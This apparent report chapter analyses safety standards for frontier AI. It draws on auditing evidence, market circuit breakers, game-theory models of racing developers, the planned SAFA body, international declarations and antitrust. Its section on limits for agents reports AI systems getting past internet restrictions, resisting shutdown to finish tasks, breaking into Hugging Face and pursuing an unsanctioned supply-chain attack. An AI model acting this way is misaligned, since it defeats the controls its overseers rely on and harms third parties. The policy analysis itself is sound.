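Sceptics object that organisations learn to produce the paperwork and carry on as before, and there is good evidence that this happens. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found that officials and companies avoided uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance procedures continued. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question.

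The trade association made outside certification compulsory for Responsible Care members from 2005, which allowed researchers to compare members with other firms before and after the change. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. An earlier version of the paper, which used a larger sample of 1,460 plants, also found no significant effect.

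The researchers suggest that auditors added little because plants already had enough reason to prevent accidents. If so, audits should have helped with pollution, where firms have less reason to act. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. These results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough to fix a weak programme, but they do not rule out a modest benefit, especially for accidents, which are too rare for a small change to show up clearly.

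One likely reason is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor an interest in finding few problems. In 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported on an experiment in Gujarat, India, involving 473 industrial plants that had to have their pollution audited. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less. Companies generally still choose and pay the certifiers of their AI management systems.

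Honest audits also need consequences. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. An earlier study by Joseph Rees had judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It could not close a plant itself, but it twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King likewise argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from campaigners to discipline their members. Random government inspections, which have reduced injuries in California, are another way to apply that pressure.

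The evidence on the institute comes from a case study with no comparison group. The nuclear industry also had unusual advantages, because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. A standards body could fairly quickly copy Gujarat's rules on how auditors are chosen and paid. Copying the nuclear industry's arrangement would be much harder, because no US regulator has the power to shut down a dangerous training run.

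## Common limits that stop a failure from spreading

Audits and inspections are meant to make failures less frequent, while other standards limit the harm from failures that still happen. A household fuse, for example, melts when the current passes a set value, whatever the cause, so the electrician doesn't need to predict what will go wrong.

Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices, and a fault makes it send £400 to the wrong account every 30 seconds. If staff notice after an hour, the firm has lost £48,000. If the firm's bank blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £5,000, the loss stops at £4,800, after six minutes. With two such faults a year, the cap reduces the expected annual loss from £96,000 to £9,600, though the agent goes wrong just as often. The bank only has to add up payments, so the cap works equally well for an opaque agent. The cap doesn't prevent harm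 that the agent can do in a single step, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger.

Stock exchanges have used such limits on automated traders for decades.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the crash. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

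Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of fears about Greek government debt. At 2.32 pm, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they absorbed the selling for nine minutes, then sold aggressively for three. With too few other buyers left, they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

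This trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by trading with one another, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had arrived. Together, the programs drove the price down.

The main share indices, already more than 4 per cent below the previous day's close, fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger another by pushing the price down. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the pause is meant to interrupt such a cascade by letting new orders arrive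 before the waiting ones trade. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

### Whether the pause caused the recovery

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' slides from CFTC and SEC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. However, the pause takes effect only after a steep fall, when bargain hunters might have stepped in anyway, and we can't tell from one event which explanation is right. The pause may have broken the cycle, but it did not restore a healthy market. FIA reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal while the number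 of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Sarao with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the fall. The state of the orders on the exchange's computers triggered the pause, so it did not depend on anyone knowing the cause.

It also did not protect individual shares, which had their own crisis from about 2.45. According to WatersTechnology, trading firms had set automatic thresholds at which their programs would withdraw. Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, but when many did so at once, hardly any genuine buyers remained. Some shares then sold for a cent or less, because the only offers to buy were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Other shares sold for $100,000 each. In all, more than 20,000 trades were at prices at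 least 60 per cent away from those of moments earlier.

The best argument for common limits is that when one firm stops trading on its own, it takes its buying out of the market while others keep selling. If the exchange halts trading for everyone instead, buyers have time to return before the next sale.

### How the limits on single shares work

By late May 2010, the SEC's staff expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual shares (Hamilton, 2010). The exchanges introduced them in June. If a large company's share price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in the share stopped for five minutes. The obvious weakness was that a single mistaken trade could trigger the halt, and the trade still stood until someone cancelled it.

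A system called Limit Up-Limit Down began to replace it in 2013. It blocks trades outside a moving band around a reference price, which is normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent on either side:

lower limit = reference price × 0.95

upper limit = reference price × 1.05

If the reference price is $40, nobody can trade the share below $38 or above $42. The reference price changes only when the five-minute average has moved at least 1 per cent away from it. An average of $39.80 would therefore not change the band, while an average of $39 would shift it to between $37.05 and $40.95. Smaller companies have a band of 10 per cent, and low-priced shares have wider ones. The band for large companies doubles for the last 25 minutes of the day.

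When the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to the lower limit and stays there for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share stops trading in it for at least five minutes. It does the same when the highest price that any buyer will pay rises to the upper limit and stays there for 15 seconds. Because the limits move with the share price, they slow a fall but don't cap it, so shares in a company that has lost half its value can still fall by half.

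US exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole market. These were not triggered during the flash crash, because the first threshold was then a 10 per cent fall. Under rules in force since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous close, and again at 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

### How well trading halts have worked

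The market-wide breakers had their first real test under these rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading stopped each time. It closed those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent, and never reached the next threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members run or use the system they were judging, and nobody knows how the same days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four days, prices ended lower than when trading stopped. If investors were reacting to real news, those further falls don't mean the halts failed, but they make the calming effect hard to demonstrate.

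The limits on single shares worked much less well on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening and the limits triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many shares opened late or were halted, so the firms could neither value the baskets reliably nor protect themselves against losses. They quoted cautiously or withdrew, and the funds' prices fell until they hit their own limits. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26 per cent, while the index fell by about 5 per cent. Exchanges later changed how they reopen halted securities.

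Economists also worry about a "magnet effect". If traders expect a halt, anyone who may need to sell later has a reason to sell now, and the rush brings the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how this can happen in a mathematical model of a market with a breaker. Evidence from real markets is less clear. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which at the time stopped any share from moving more than 7 per cent in a day. They found that prices rose markedly faster as they neared the upper limit, but only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they neared the lower limit, which is the one a panic would hit.

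In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day of trading, and again three days later. Each time, the fall reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down, but the small gap between the thresholds gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly. The first two American thresholds are six percentage points apart, which may be one reason the American halts in March 2020 worked better.

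### Limits on a firm's own program

Price bands protect the market, but a firm can still ruin itself with trades inside them. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. About 45 minutes of trading led to a loss of more than $460 million. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that would block orders above a preset limit on their exposure. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate, partly because Knight had not linked its financial limits to the account where the unwanted trades were accumulating.

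Knight's case resembles a company running AI agents more closely than the flash crash does. One organisation's program made errors very quickly, and a simple cap would have prevented most of the damage even if nobody understood the fault. A binding rule also existed, but Knight had not followed it properly.

### Limits for AI agents

The voluntary US practices of October 2026 also recommend limits that resemble those in finance. Operators should give an agent only the access that its task requires. According to The Vanguard USA, the agent's network traffic should go only to approved destinations and pass through a monitored gateway. Operators should pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy the model. They should also have rules for shutting agents down after unintended activity, or when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

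The rule about monitors is especially sensible, because an operator is relying on luck if an agent keeps working while its monitor is broken. But unlike the price bands, these practices set no common numerical limit, and each operator defines the boundaries for its own agents.

The UK's AISI gave its view of the challenges facing frontier developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October. The same day, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

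There is some evidence that monitoring helps. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had misbehaved, and found that new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and missed only those it judged to be low severity. The evidence on automatic shutdown is less reassuring. According to OpenAI's report, as described in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a training run failed to stop automatically on 20 September after an agent got past its internet restrictions. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers. It needs to test each layer with the other switched off, in case they share a flaw.

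### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

CME could stop E-Mini trading everywhere by stopping its own computers. Ordinary shares trade on many exchanges, but those exchanges must all follow a single plan. AI agents have no comparable central control. They run on machines owned by many companies in many countries, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. A developer can cut off its own agents, but it cannot halt a competitor's agents or recall a copy of its model that someone has already taken. Tightly coupled systems need a limit at every connection through which a failure could spread, and these connections have many owners.

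Exchanges can also cancel trades after a halt, but even that takes time. In its review of the crash, CME Group noted that many share trades from 6 May remained unsettled on 10 May. Most harm an agent could do has no equivalent remedy, since nobody can cancel a password leak or the hours a hospital spent without its records. A gateway that blocks an agent's action beforehand is therefore more useful than a pause afterwards.

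Stopping is also usually safe in a market. Investors may lose money while they wait, but a five-minute trading halt does not injure anyone. An agent that controls the cooling of a chemical plant, however, can't just stop. Its shutdown rule has to specify who or what takes over, and engineers have to test the handover.

Trading programs also differ from some AI models in how they respond to limits. A trading program waits during a halt because nothing in it is designed to resist stopping. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, reported that several models interfered with a shutdown procedure so that they could finish a set of maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind then found that two of these models complied when told clearly that shutdown took priority, so the behaviour may have come from unclear instructions rather than a wish to survive.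 But an agent can defeat a limit without such a wish if it treats the limit as an obstacle to its task.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the US agencies advise operators to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". On 23 October, AISI published an examination of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that goes through software or services on which others rely. An exchange can set its price bands once and review them every few years, but a limit on an agent needs a fresh test with each more capable model, because the new model may get past a control that held against the last one.

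## Agreement among competing developers

A cautious AI developer can hold back only its own systems, unlike a stock exchange, which can halt every trader at once. Thorough testing takes staff and delays releases, so a company that does it while its competitors don't may lose customers, investors and researchers to them. The company also pays for all of its own testing, although everyone benefits when a disaster is prevented. Each company may therefore spend less on safety than all of them would choose if they could decide together.

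Speakers on a panel in New Delhi in October 2026 described this pressure, according to *TASI 2026* (The Indian Express, 2026). Rohit Kumar of the policy firm The Quantum Hub said that AI companies have reason to keep the public's trust but compete in a very fast-moving field. Pragya Misra of OpenAI said that her company had slowed some training for safety, and that it wanted to be the first to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do).

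In 2019, Cihon warned that governments, too, might start a race to the bottom by offering AI companies incentives without tightening oversight to match. He argued that international standards could counter this by spreading good practice and building trust. International standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. These bodies also give competitors a place to settle disagreements. When a laboratory publicly commits to a specific standard, others learn something about how the laboratory works.

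Cihon expected modest agreements to make stronger ones possible. The Vienna Convention of 1985, for example, gave countries a framework for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set limits on the chemicals that damage it. He conceded that standards also make development more efficient, which could speed up the race. He proposed including safety practices in the standards, along with a way to enforce them.

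### When trust is enough

Suppose that firms A and B must each choose between developing carefully and developing fast. These invented numbers show what A gains, after allowing for any danger it creates for itself:

| A's choice | If B is careful | If B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

B faces the same choice. Both firms do best if both are careful, but a careful firm gets nothing if its rival is fast. If p is the chance that B is careful, A can expect 4p from care and 3p + 2(1 − p) from speed. Care is worthwhile when

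4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

A must therefore think it at least two-thirds likely that B is careful. A written standard helps by defining what "careful" means, but B's signature gives A little reassurance if a fast firm would sign too. Verification can raise A's confidence. Suppose A starts out thinking that B is equally likely to be careful or fast. Inspectors pass every careful firm and catch a share q of the fast ones. If B passes, the chance that it is careful becomes

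0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − q)) = 1 / (2 − q).

This reaches two thirds when q is one half, so inspectors who catch only half of the cheats could be good enough, as long as B can be equally sure of A.

Suppose a fast firm facing a careful one gains 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company with a much better model keeps most of the market. A then gains more by being fast, whatever B does: 5 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if B is fast. Even perfect proof that B is careful doesn't help, because A can gain by taking advantage of B's care. A standard without penalties no longer makes either firm careful.

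If inspectors caught half of the fast firms, a penalty above 2 would make care the better choice against a careful rival, because the expected loss would exceed the extra 1 that speed brings. Each firm would still need to trust the other to be careful, since a careful firm would do badly against a fast one. With a penalty above 4, care would be the better choice whatever the other firm did.

Nobody knows which version of the game is closer to frontier AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its progress, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the idea, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each of them may prefer to be careful if the others are too. But a company that planned to race ahead would also want its rivals to slow down, so the endorsements don't show which version applies. Meta's chief executive,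 Mark Zuckerberg, argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, which, if true, would make an agreement unnecessary.

### What competitors should know about one another

Verification gives competitors information, and some kinds of information could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety work to do. Safety work slows a team down, but the less of it the winner has done, the higher the chance of disaster. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own.

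Suppose, for example, that two teams care only about winning, and that ability and safety are each measured from 0 to 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Both teams know that their abilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The weaker team could drop all its precautions and score 0.6, so the stronger team can't raise its safety above 0.1 without risking defeat. At that level, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

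If each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the stronger team leads by one third of the scale on average. With full knowledge, the average chance of disaster is therefore about 67 per cent. If neither team knows any ability, even its own, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Ignorance lowers the risk because a team that cannot see how close the race is has less reason to give up safety for a narrow win.

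The model assumes one race with one winner. Real developers release new models every few months and publish their test scores, so they already know roughly who is ahead. The result still matters for designing a standard, because learning that a rival is careful has a different effect from learning that it is only slightly behind. Cihon likewise warns that open reporting of capabilities could become dangerous, and prefers partial openness between laboratories.

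The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a safety test, but it also measures ability. One solution is for outside auditors to see the full results and tell competitors only whether the developer met the standard.

Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a more direct form of verification, a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models for weaknesses, with a guarantee that neither will keep the other's data. A rival has the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them. Because the agreement would cover only models already on sale, it could miss failures during internal testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

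### The weight of those left out

An agreement can work well among its members and still leave most of the danger in place. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Assume that these chances are independent, so that one developer's catastrophe makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

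1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If four developers adopt a standard that halves their risk, the total falls to

1 − 0.99^4 × 0.98 ≈ 5.9 per cent.

Now suppose that the developer outside the agreement has a 10 per cent chance. The same standard then achieves less:

| | Before the standard | After four developers halve their risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth developer at 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
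| Fifth developer at 10 per cent | 17.0 per cent | 13.5 per cent |

Reducing the riskiest developer's risk from 10 to 2 per cent would by itself cut the total from 17.0 to 9.6 per cent, more than twice the improvement from halving the risk of the other four. Treating the companies' risks as independent is convenient but unrealistic, because competition links their behaviour and they share many methods. Even so, if one developer is much more dangerous than the rest, recruiting it would probably reduce the total risk more than refining the rules for those who have already joined.

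The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting its members' trade with nonmembers in the chemicals it controlled. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. AI developers are harder to exclude from trade, since anyone can copy a published model over the internet, but large customers could still refuse to buy from a company outside an agreement.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

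On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA is best treated as a plan until the companies announce a launch or publish a charter.

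Li Jia gives the fullest account of SAFA's intended work in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Wallstreetcn article that draws on The Information's report. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that it has enough resources.

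The companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Li Jia, that plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. This omission matters because FINRA's authority comes largely from law. Most US brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A voluntary SAFA could help companies that want to be careful and need to know whether their rivals are careful too,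 but it would do much less where companies benefit from cheating.

An earlier joint effort has also been disappointing. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum's *Our purpose* already called for further work on safety standards and evaluations. Li Jia cites someone involved in the Forum's work who doubts that another organisation will solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public worry.

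At the White House on 29 September, six US companies voluntarily promised internal controls and outside assessments. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use consumer law to punish a company that publicly makes such promises and breaks them. A company could weaken that threat by making its promises vague. The institute also likes letting companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. The experiment in Gujarat gives a strong reason to worry about that freedom, because auditors there reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose or paid them.

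### The 21-country statement and the Paris call

Governments have also sought agreement. On 22 September, the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, including assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards, check compliance, and bring states together when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds.

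The statement's signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The US and China, which lead AI development, did not sign, and neither did the UK, France, Japan or India.

French President Emmanuel Macron led the next attempt, hosting a meeting on 9 November that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The call says that common technical standards would support this framework and keep pace with the models' abilities. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reports that the companies also agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down systems when things go wrong.

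Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Four civil society groups joined them, and others can still sign, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). (OpenAI and Hugging Face, the attacker's developer and the victim in July, are thus on the same list.)

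The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. The UK and Japan also attended without signing, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so two developers could run the same test, get the same worrying result, and make opposite decisions about release.

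The US absence probably reflects policy. At a conference in Singapore in October, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called for minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those for accounting. At the same event, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, opposed handing cybersecurity to international institutions, which he considered slow and bureaucratic (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*).

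Voluntary cooperation can also weaken after it begins. Fladgate reports that Anthropic, which later signed the Paris call, decided in September not to give the UK's AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first such refusal for a major model, and AISI had no power to require access. Still, one refusal does not end a practice that most developers have followed for two years.

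### The antitrust dispute

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell or how quickly they improve it. Amodei accepts that an agreement to slow AI development could break this law, and wants the US government to issue a narrow waiver for discussions about safety. His argument fits the two-firm game, because if each company would lose too much by being careful alone, a law that stops them from coordinating could leave them all moving too fast.

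The leading AI companies could use a safety agreement to protect their position, raise prices and delay improvements that customers want. Fladgate reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

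A historical case gives Ferguson's side some support. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, and won the vote by 394 to 390. Burning plastic can give off toxic fumes, so they had a safety argument as well as a commercial motive. In 1988, the US Supreme Court refused to exempt their actions from antitrust law.

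Developers can cooperate on most safety work without agreeing to slow down. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed. A common test or incident report form leaves each company free to compete on its products. Since 2004, US law has limited the damages that a standards body can owe in an antitrust case if it uses open and balanced procedures and notifies the authorities. The limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

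In the White House accord, the six signatories say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this sentence may serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. It may reassure companies that the present administration won't sue them, but an accord can't change the law or stop private plaintiffs from suing. A better arrangement would let companies agree on tests, safeguards and warnings in meetings that outsiders attend, and leave any common limit on the pace of development to governments.

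### Smaller and open-weight developers

A standard can shut out competitors even if its authors mean well. Suppose the required tests cost $10 million. That is 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion budget but 20 per cent of a $50 million one. Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to run, face a further obstacle because they can't promise to shut down copies on other people's computers.

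Li Jia reports fears that SAFA would make it harder for some competitors, especially open-weight developers, to help write the standards. The three founding companies would also help define what counts as a "frontier" model, and so help decide which rivals need an assessment. Their defenders can reply that the rules would apply only to very capable models. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later.

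Exempting small developers spares them the cost, but it also creates the gap that made the fifth developer so important in the calculation. Company size is therefore a poor basis for an exemption. A standard could instead set requirements by what a model can do, charge small developers lower fees, and give them votes on the rules. Open-weight developers can't recall a model after releasing it, so they would need stricter tests before release instead of a promise to shut it down. Such terms need not drive open-weight developers away. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both publish the weights of some models, signed the Paris call.

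### Whether standards slow only the careful

Careful companies are the most likely to adopt a demanding standard. If it slows them down, less careful ones may overtake them and gain more customers, money and influence over how others build AI. Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. BetaKit likewise questions how effective the Paris call can be without wider support, especially from the US and China.

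In the five-developer calculation, the fifth developer can cancel the benefit of halving the other four developers' risk by speeding up. If its own risk starts at 10 per cent, a rise to about 13.6 per cent is enough, which is not a large increase for a company that sees a chance to take the lead. If it starts at 2 per cent, its risk would have to nearly triple, to about 5.9 per cent.

However, a developer outside the agreement might not speed up. If it was cutting corners to keep up with the leaders, it would feel less pressure to do so once they slowed down. Some safeguards also take little time, such as telling other companies about a software flaw that agents have exploited. Staying outside one agreement doesn't make a company reckless. Google and Meta, for example, did not sign the Paris call, but both signed the White House accord.

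Companies could also reduce the danger of moving first by making their promises conditional. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. No country had to accept its limits while most of its competitors did not. Developers could add a similar clause to an AI standard, so that its costly requirements start only when companies with most of the world's frontier computing power have signed. The clause would address the fear of being the only careful company, but inspectors would still have to catch members that cheat.

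## How standards acquire the force of law, and how fast they can be written

An agreement among AI developers binds only those who sign it, whereas a law can also bind those who refuse. Legislators usually leave the technical details of such a law to standards that others have written. Sometimes courts or insurers give force to a standard without any new law.

### Four routes from a voluntary text to a duty

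A standard gains the force of law most directly when a statute names it and requires people to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, a state can require every new boiler to meet an engineering society's code instead of copying hundreds of rules into its own law. If the statute names one edition, the requirements stay the same until legislators amend it, but if it adopts whatever edition is current, a private committee can change people's legal duties without a legislative vote.

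The EU mostly uses a less direct route called the presumption of conformity, which the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only essential requirements. The Commission then asks a European standards body to supply the technical detail, checks the result against the law, and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, authorities must presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirement it covers. For example, if the law requires software for ranking job applicants to be suitably accurate, a maker that follows the listed standard on accuracy is presumed to comply, while a maker that doesn't must convince the authorities with its own evidence. The standard remains voluntary, but few companies want the extra work and uncertainty of not following it.

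Courts can also use a standard to decide whether someone was negligent. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932, in which two tugs without working radio receivers missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safety test by showing that its competitors skipped it. A published standard would help a victim show what a reasonable developer does. But negligence law applies only after the harm, the victim has to prove what caused it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

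Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, unless a customer meets a standard. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged nuclear operators on how well they governed risk, not just on whether they met the regulatory minimum. This pressure is weaker for the largest losses. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps a nuclear operator's liability at the insurance available to the industry, so an insurer has no financial reason to worry about damage above the cap. Insurers can also exclude a risk instead of setting conditions for covering it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts model policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

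### Standards as the building blocks of AI law

O'Keefe and colleagues based their 2022 argument on the first two routes. In the US, they write, safety experts first converge informally on good practices. Private standards bodies turn some of these into standards, legislators who want to regulate adopt the suitable ones, and international bodies spread them to other countries. A 1995 US law and government instructions favour adopting private standards over having agencies write their own.

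O'Keefe and colleagues' main conclusion is that safety researchers should start work on standards before there is an obvious need, because a standard takes years to write and a competent body to write it takes longer to build. Legislators tend to use what is ready when they decide to act. If nobody has turned the best safety practices for advanced AI into a standard by then, the law will probably leave them out. The researchers also suggested investigating a new body for advanced AI that would publish its standards free of charge, update them very quickly, and say how much each one reduces the worst risks.

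Events since then have partly supported them. The EU built much of its AI Act on standards and had to postpone that part because the standards weren't ready. California, however, passed a law for frontier developers even though there was no technical standard to put in it.

### Steam boilers

The steam boiler is the classic case of a standard that became law and was followed by far fewer disasters. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, counted 170 explosions in the US in 1880, which killed 259 people, and 533 in 1910, which killed 280. (The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors gives 1,300 to 1,400 explosions a year by 1910, presumably because it uses a broader definition.)

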